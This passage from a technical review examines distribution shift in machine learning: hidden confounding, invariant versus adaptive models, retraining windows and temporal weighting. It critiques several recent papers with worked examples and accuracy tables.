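A simplified case shows why summaries of each environment's inputs help. Suppose y = x − 2u, where the confounder u is nearly constant within each environment and about equal to the average of x there. Within each environment, y rises with x. Environments with a higher average x also have a higher u, so if their averages are far enough apart, a line through the pooled data slopes downwards. A regression that also takes the environment's average x as an input can learn y = x − 2 × average, which also works in a new environment.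 But someone has to calculate the new average from a batch of unlabelled inputs, so this is a form of adaptation.

Reddy and colleagues also give a general argument based on mutual information. I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A;B|C) is the same when C is already known. Write φ for the features the model extracts, Ŷ for its prediction and E for the environment. Then

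I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ) + ½[I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y)] + ½[I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)]

The first term, called conditional informativeness, is the information the features contain about the label within each environment. The second, the residual, is the information about the label that is in the features but not in the prediction. The brackets contain four measures of how the features and labels differ between environments.

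This formula is correct. Reddy and colleagues then claim that the brackets vanish when a hidden confounder affects both X and Y and the direct effect runs in only one direction. That would leave

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

so the way to better predictions would be to learn the relation within each environment.

The proof of this second formula doesn't work. The two brackets are always equal, because both are the information that φ gives about Y in the pooled data minus the information it gives within environments. But in the proof, when X causes Y, the first bracket is at most zero and the second is at least zero, which can both be true only if they are zero. These inequalities are derived from the paths in the causal graph, but a graph shows which variables can depend on each other, not how strongly, so it can't establish either one.

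A small example shows that the formula can be wrong. One hospital treats severe cases, and 90% of its patients have a certain sign and 90% have the disease. At an equally large second hospital, both figures are 10%. Within each hospital, the sign and the disease are independent, so the second formula says that the sign carries no information. In the pooled data, however, the sign matches the disease in 82% of patients, which is worth 0.32 bits. (The claim assumes some direct effect of the sign on the disease, but a slight one would hardly change these figures.)

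Even a correct formula of this kind couldn't show whether a model will still predict correctly after a reversal. Reddy and colleagues note that a classifier that is always wrong has as much mutual information with the label as one that is always right.

### Confounding in the real data

Reddy and colleagues estimated how much P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) differed between environments in eight tabular datasets. All four distributions differed in every dataset, which the researchers take as a sign that hidden confounding shifts occur in practice.

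Confounding could produce this pattern, but so could separate causes. If one US state has older residents and also stricter rules for food stamps, all four distributions can differ without any confounder. The significance tests add little evidence of confounding, because with 40,000 examples even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

Some of the estimates are also impossible. The change in P(Y|X), measured by I(Y;E|X), can't exceed 1 bit for a label with two values, but the estimates for seven of the eight datasets lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The two brackets should also be equal, but the estimates give them different values. For hospital readmission, one is −0.01 and the other is −1.96. The estimation method therefore seems to have failed for the quantity that matters most to the paper's argument.

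Their accuracy results agree broadly with those of Nastl and Hardt. The table gives the average accuracy in new environments for each set of features:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
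| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method was least accurate when it used only the causal features. But three of the five methods were slightly less accurate with all the features than with the arguably causal ones, so these results don't show that every extra feature helps.

They are also averages over five random choices of settings, which may disadvantage methods that need careful tuning. After tuning on five datasets, the neural network averaged 80.9% accuracy, group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. Part of IRM's deficit came from unstable training on the diabetes data, where its accuracy was 43% with a standard deviation of 32 points. Without that dataset, IRM was still about 9 points behind the neural network.

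Reddy and colleagues also found that conditional informativeness rose in 64% to 89% of comparisons as they added features. This would be expected even without a confounder, since adding features can't reduce the information they contain about the label. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders. Its suggestions, such as a state's economic policies, were plausible, but that isn't evidence that they caused the shift.

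The real-data results are therefore consistent with hidden confounding but do not show that it occurred. A more direct test would be to record a suspected confounder, add it to the model and check whether P(Y|X) becomes stable. Cai and colleagues came close to this when they added education to their employment model. The simulation supports the advice about proxies, but only for data generated in the same way.

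### Benchmarks without a reversed correlation

A third explanation is that the benchmarks rarely contain the kind of shift that invariance protects against. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the datasets on which Nastl and Hardt had found the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, were those whose relation to the label had changed most. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed, so it is unsurprising that adding them helped.

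Causal mechanisms are supposed to be stable, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that there were unrecorded confounders. The second explanation is consistent with the work of Reddy and colleagues. Nastl and Hardt could reply that anyone who applies causal methods to such data will face the same problem, and that they never claimed to have found all the causes. They also point out that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching much more in Tennessee than in California.

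Machlanski and colleagues then ran a simulation with a causal feature x and a group of other features r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

The model with all the features did better when s was 1 in the test data, as in training, but the model with only x did better when s was −1, which reversed the relation with r.

If x and r are independent and b·r has mean 0 and variance v, the unstable relation must lose more than half of its strength before ignoring it gives a lower error. Apart from the noise, the model with all the features has an average squared error of (1 − s)²v and the model with only x has an error of s²v, so the two are equal at s = 0.5. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features do best only after a strong shift.

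Machlanski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Salaudeen and colleagues that describes a reversal condition of this kind for benchmarks. The 2026 paper *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* draws a similar distinction. In coloured digits and similar image sets, the misleading signal is simple and shifts strongly, which suits methods that use environments or groups. In collections such as DomainBed, a standard set of image benchmarks, the shifts are subtler and involve many features at once, so these methods have less signal to use.

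However, most invariance methods hardly improved on ERM even when Tan and colleagues tested them on reversed data. This may be partly because, as with the coloured digits, the models were chosen using data similar to the training data.

Natural reversals do occur, as when Canada's governing and opposition parties swapped roles. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical tasks where earlier research suggests causal methods may help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of recording system. They argue that it is up to supporters of causal methods to produce real benchmarks where these methods succeed. Neither side has measured how often reversals happen to models in ordinary use.

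### Choosing between invariance and adaptation

If a developer knows nothing about the new mix, the choice depends on how likely a large shift is. In the S and M example, suppose b will either stay at 0.9 or fall to 0.1. Following S gives an accuracy of 0.75 in both cases, while following M gives 0.86 if b stays at 0.9 and 0.14 if it falls. S has the higher expected accuracy if the probability of the fall is above about 15%. A developer who cares more about the worst case than the average should choose S at an even lower probability.

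If the new mix can be estimated, adapting to it is more accurate than both. A model that adjusts correctly has an accuracy of 0.86 in either case. To do better than following S, it has to get the direction of the link right at least 85% of the time. The earlier test of how often S and M agree easily achieves this with 100 unlabelled scans.

Unlabelled data can also mislead if the method uses them badly. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared several methods on image sets with misleading backgrounds, gender and colours, using very little unlabelled data from the new environment. Methods that match the overall distribution of features between old and new data did poorly, some of them worse than ERM. The S and M example shows one reason. M is equally common before and after the shift, so matching its distribution gives no reason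 to reject it. The paper's proposed method doesn't rely on such matching, and its reported gains over ERM are 38.9% on birds with misleading backgrounds, 49.5% on photographs of celebrities and 6.6% on coloured digits.

Both approaches fail if the relation assumed to be stable changes. In the earlier example where new software reversed the disease sign and the hospitals stayed the same, a model that follows S is right for only 25% of scans. An adapted model would wrongly treat the change in agreement between S and M as a reversal at the hospitals, predict the opposite of M, and be right for 14%. The original model, unchanged, would still be right for 86%.

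## Updating a model as the frequencies change

If labelled data keep arriving after deployment, a developer can retrain the model as the link between label and confounder changes. Each month or year then counts as one environment, and the developer has to decide how much past data to train on. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining on a sliding window, which contains only the newest data, from retraining on the full history. The developer can retrain at fixed intervals or only when a drift test signals a change.

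### How long the window should be

Recent data reflect the current frequencies, but there are few of them. Older data are plentiful but contain outdated associations. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate what share of next month's scans will show a disease. The share has been falling by 2 percentage points a month and will be 50% next month, and the hospital labels 50 scans a month (the figures are invented). Its estimate is the average over the window:

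| Window | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 3 months | 4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 7 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| 12 months | 13 | 2.0 | 13.1 |

The total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. Three months is the best of these windows. With 500 scans a month, one month would be best, with a total error of 3.0 points. A shorter window is also better when change is faster. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same result for systems that learn from stored experience, where the best weight on old data falls as the change gets larger.

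*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares models with different window sizes for detecting anomalies. After the data changed, a model with a window of 2,000 examples adapted more slowly than one with a window of 100, but it ended up performing better.

A sudden reversal makes the choice of window more important. In the example with the disease sign S and the scanner's mark M, suppose b falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after five years. The hospital retrains at the end of every month, with enough scans to make sampling error negligible. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained model on new scans:

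| Months since the reversal | 3-month window | 12-month window | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The accuracy of 0.75 comes from windows that contain scans from both before and after the reversal. This mix partly balances the cells, so the model follows S. A model trained on the full history would need nearly 28 years of new data before it learned to predict the opposite of M. This is why Landeiro and Culotta found it worthwhile to discard much of the older data after Canada's change of government.

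Retraining too soon after a sudden change leaves too little data, and waiting too long keeps an outdated model in use. In *When to Retrain after Drift*, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) propose a test for whether there is enough new data, which needs neither labels nor trial retraining. The test predicts each new observation from earlier ones, giving more weight to those that followed similar observations. It triggers retraining when increasing this weight no longer raises the error at any step and there are enough similar cases. They report that the test matched or beat retraining with the best fixed amount of data on four datasets. But it assumes that each observation largely determines the next, as in a machine's sensor readings but not in records of successive hospital patients.

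### Weighting past periods

A window gives each past period either full weight or none. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, allow anything in between. Their method, RIDER, trains the model to

minimise Σ βk × (average loss on the data from k periods ago)

where the weights βk add up to 1. To find the best weights, they assume that the distribution changes through many small, random disturbances. They divide all possible examples into m groups that are equally common in an underlying distribution. In each period, a random factor W with an average of 1 multiplies each group's share. The factors are independent between groups but can be correlated over time.

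Under this model, the expected extra loss in the next period is proportional to

E[(W_next − Σ βk Wk)²] + Σ βk² m/nk

where Wk is the factor from k periods ago and nk is the number of examples from that period. The first term measures how badly the weighted past matches the next period. The second is sampling noise, which is high when most of the weight falls on a small sample.

The best weights depend on how long the disturbances last. In the simplest autoregressive model, each factor's deviation from average is ρ times its previous deviation plus new noise. Suppose ρ is 0.8, W has a variance of 1 and there are only two past periods. If both samples are very large, the best weights are 0.9 on the newer period and 0.1 on the older one. If m/n is 1, so that sampling noise matters as much as the shifts, the best weights are 0.57 and 0.43.

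Common ways of weighting past data are special cases of the best weighting. When sampling noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. When the shifts dominate and follow the autoregressive model, the newest period gets most of the weight. If part of each disturbance also disappears after one period, the best weights decline exponentially with age.

Jeong and colleagues estimate the weights in two ways. The first assumes a mixture of these three patterns and chooses the proportions by cross-validation, which tests each choice on held-out data. The second uses test functions, which are quantities such as the average of each feature, and finds the weights that best predict later averages from past ones. In theory, almost any test functions will work, because a random shift disturbs every average in proportion to its natural variability.

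This rule fails under a confounding shift. In the S and M example, the averages of S and M don't depend on b, so a hospital relying on them would pool all its data. The test functions would have to include either the agreement between S and M or the label. Jeong and colleagues intend their model for the random changes that remain after a developer has dealt with the predictable ones, and suggest that a combined model might suit some applications better.

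They tested the method on three problems:

- **Yearbook portraits.** They took networks that 11 methods had produced from portraits taken before 1970, trained a small additional network on each one's internal features with weighted data, and tested on later portraits. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 11 cases, by 0.2 to 5.6 points. For ordinary training, it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. The comparison is with the original networks, not with the same additional network trained on equally weighted data, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.
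- **Stock volatility.** Across 15 stock indices, the method had a lower error than pooling or using only the last ten weeks, but was no better than ordinary exponential weights.
- **Taxi rides.** To predict how long New York taxi rides would take in December 2022, they weighted the three previous Decembers by how similar each year's November was to November 2022. The method usually gave 2020 no weight, and gave 2019 slightly more than 2021. It beat both pooling and using only 2021.

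The taxi result shows that the newest data aren't always the most relevant. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the pandemic made 2020 unusual. The method also did better with test functions based on travel speed, which depends on the outcome, than with ones based only on distance.

### Models that use the date

Another approach is to train one model on all periods and let its predictions depend on the date. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, start from the observation that the same value can mean different things at different times. A salary that was high ten years ago may be average now.

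Their model first turns the date into a list of numbers that can represent trends and cycles. A small network uses this list to choose three settings for each feature x: a scale a, an offset c and a shape λ. The model then replaces x with

a × YJ(x; λ) + c

where YJ is the Yeo–Johnson transformation. For x ≥ 0 and λ other than 0, it equals [(x + 1)^λ − 1]/λ. With λ = 1, it leaves x unchanged. With λ = 0.5, it turns 3, 8 and 15 into 2, 4 and 6, which pulls in a long tail of high values. The model can apply the same adjustment to its internal features and its output.

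Cai and Ye compared 20 methods on the eight datasets of TabReD, a benchmark of tabular data that change over time. The table gives the average rank of some of them, where lower is better:

| Model | No date | Date as an extra input | Date adjusts the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 16.0 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| TabM (an ensemble of networks) | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| CatBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 4.4 | – | – |

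The differences behind these ranks are often tiny. On one dataset, adjusting the features raised TabM's ranking score from 0.9640 to 0.9641. The simple network improved by 2.09% on average, but about two-thirds of that came from a single dataset, where its error fell by 11%. Adjusting only the input features gave 87% of the average gain.

In the S and M example, the method could reduce the scale of M, and even reverse its sign, as the link between hospital and disease changed. But it would have to learn this trend from the training periods, so it could not extrapolate to a sudden reversal that came after them.

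Other methods model changes in the causal relations themselves. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) trains a network on many artificial datasets whose causal relations shift over time, so that it can recognise and extrapolate such shifts in new data without further training. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called SYNC. One of its examples is a traffic camera that took most of its pictures with vehicles by day and most of those without vehicles in the evening or at night, so a model can use the light to predict whether there is a vehicle.

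SYNC compresses each input into two sets of hidden features, one that stays stable over time and one that changes. Within each set, it tries to select the causal features by looking for those that are similar among examples with the same label. Another part of the model tracks how the relation between these features and the label changes. The table gives average accuracy on future periods:

| Data | Ordinary training | SYNC |
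|---|---|---|
| Simulation (Circle) | 49.9% | 84.7% |
| Simulation (Sine) | 63.0% | 76.1% |
| Rotated digits | 43.6% | 50.8% |
| Yearbook portraits | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Traffic cameras | 66.3% | 72.2% |
| Electricity supply | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Online news | 65.9% | 65.6% |

SYNC gained an average of 18.4 points over ordinary training on the first three datasets, where the researchers created the change, but only 2.3 points on the other four. Ordinary training here means training once on the first half of the periods, with no later updates, so the table doesn't show whether SYNC would beat retraining the model every period.

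He et al. also assume that causal features vary less than misleading ones among examples with the same label. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy, but a strong confounder can make it false. In the S and M example at b = 0.9, M matches the label in 86% of scans and S in only 75%, so M varies less.

### How updating fails

In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that learns continuously may adapt to changes in a confounder rather than to changes in what causes the label. In their example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, so does the association between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment works as well as before. Following the new association helps prediction as long as the updates keep up with it, but they could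 fall behind for several reasons.

Labels often arrive late. If the hospital with the falling disease rate gets its labels three months late, every window shifts back three months, which adds 6 points of bias. The best window is then two months, and its total error is about 10 points instead of 5.7. The delay can also depend on the outcome. A patient who relapses gets a label immediately, but a patient who doesn't gets one only when the follow-up ends, so the newest labelled examples will contain too many relapses.

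Rare cells can be missing from a short window, which makes balancing impossible. If a cell contains 1% of scans, a month with 50 scans has none from that cell 61% of the time, and even three months have none 22% of the time. One solution is to use a separate window for each cell. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) does something similar for a system that predicts interference, by keeping the K newest samples of each state. A small K removes outdated samples quickly but makes the estimates noisier. Samples from rare cells will also be older. At 50 scans a month, the newest 50 scans from a cell with a 45% share cover about two months, but those from a cell with a 5% share cover 20 months. Separate windows therefore work only if the scans within each cell still look the same.

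The model's decisions can determine which labels the developer gets. Suppose doctors order a confirming test only for patients the model classifies as ill. If the model follows M, the developer then gets new labels only for scans with M = 1. After the reversal, only 14% of these patients are ill, so the retrained model learns to classify them as healthy. For scans with M = 0, it has only the old labels, most of which are also healthy, although 86% of these patients are now ill. The model would stop classifying anyone as ill, and the hospital would get no more labels to correct it. Testing a small random sample of all patients would prevent this.

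An old association can also return after it has dropped out of the training window. Suppose b switches between 0.9 and 0.1 every six months. With a three-month window, accuracy after each switch is 0.14 for the first month, 0.75 for the next two and 0.86 for the last three. The average is 0.70, which is worse than the 0.75 from always following S. A 12-month window always contains six months at each value of b, so the model follows S and scores a steady 0.75. A developer who recognised the pattern could keep a model for each phase, as Widmer and Kubat's algorithms kept old rules, and score up to 0.86.

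### Testing in time order

Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets hides these failures, as it did in the malware tests described earlier. Suppose the hospital has 12 months of scans and the link reversed at the start of the last month. With a random split, the model follows M and has a test accuracy of 80%. If the hospital instead trains on the first 11 months and tests on the last, the accuracy is 14%, which is the accuracy the model would have on new patients.

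The same applies to choosing a window length or a set of weights. A developer can train on the data up to one month, test on the next, and repeat this through the history. Each training set should include only labels that had arrived by that date. But the test can't prepare a model for changes that the history doesn't contain. For example, if the link never reversed in the past, a long window will look best.

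Average accuracy on later periods doesn't show how much updating would have helped. To measure this, Iovine and colleagues turn their comparison of old and newly trained models, described earlier, into a ratio:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, and g can't exceed 1. The Temporal Adaptation Score compares the two accuracies over all later test periods. The Stability Horizon is the longest gap after which g is still above a chosen threshold, so it estimates how long a model can go without retraining.

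In the S and M example, a model that follows S has an accuracy of 0.75 both before and after the reversal, so its accuracy alone would not reveal a problem. A newly trained model would score 0.86, so g is 0.87 and the developer loses 0.11 in accuracy by not adapting.

Iovine and colleagues applied these measures to satellite images, with a threshold of 0.6 for the Stability Horizon:

| Method | Accuracy in training year | Accuracy in later years | Adaptation score | Stability Horizon |
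|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo (with a streaming classifier) | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years |
| Fine-tuning on each new year | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years |

MoCo was the most accurate in the training year but lost accuracy fastest. Synaptic Intelligence, which limits changes to what the model learned earlier, had the best adaptation score, even though fine-tuning was slightly more accurate in later years. This can happen because the score compares each method with a newer version of itself. Judging by the scores, the newer versions were about 33% accurate for Synaptic Intelligence and 36% for fine-tuning. A method can therefore score well with mediocre accuracy in every period, so developers should also check accuracy.

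The Stability Horizon can also mislead when an association returns. It depends on the last time g is above the threshold, so if a model fails for three years and then recovers, its horizon includes those three years.

A third measure, the Drift Horizon, is the time until the accumulated change in accuracy passes a threshold. It averaged 6.0 to 6.7 years for all six methods, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit on adaptation. But their data covered only six later years, and models that never passed the threshold got a value of 7. Fine-tuned models never passed it in eight of ten cases, so the similar averages probably reflect the length of the test.

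All three measures require labels from the later periods, so a developer can calculate them only afterwards. They can help set a retraining schedule from past data, but they can't show whether the model in use today is out of date.
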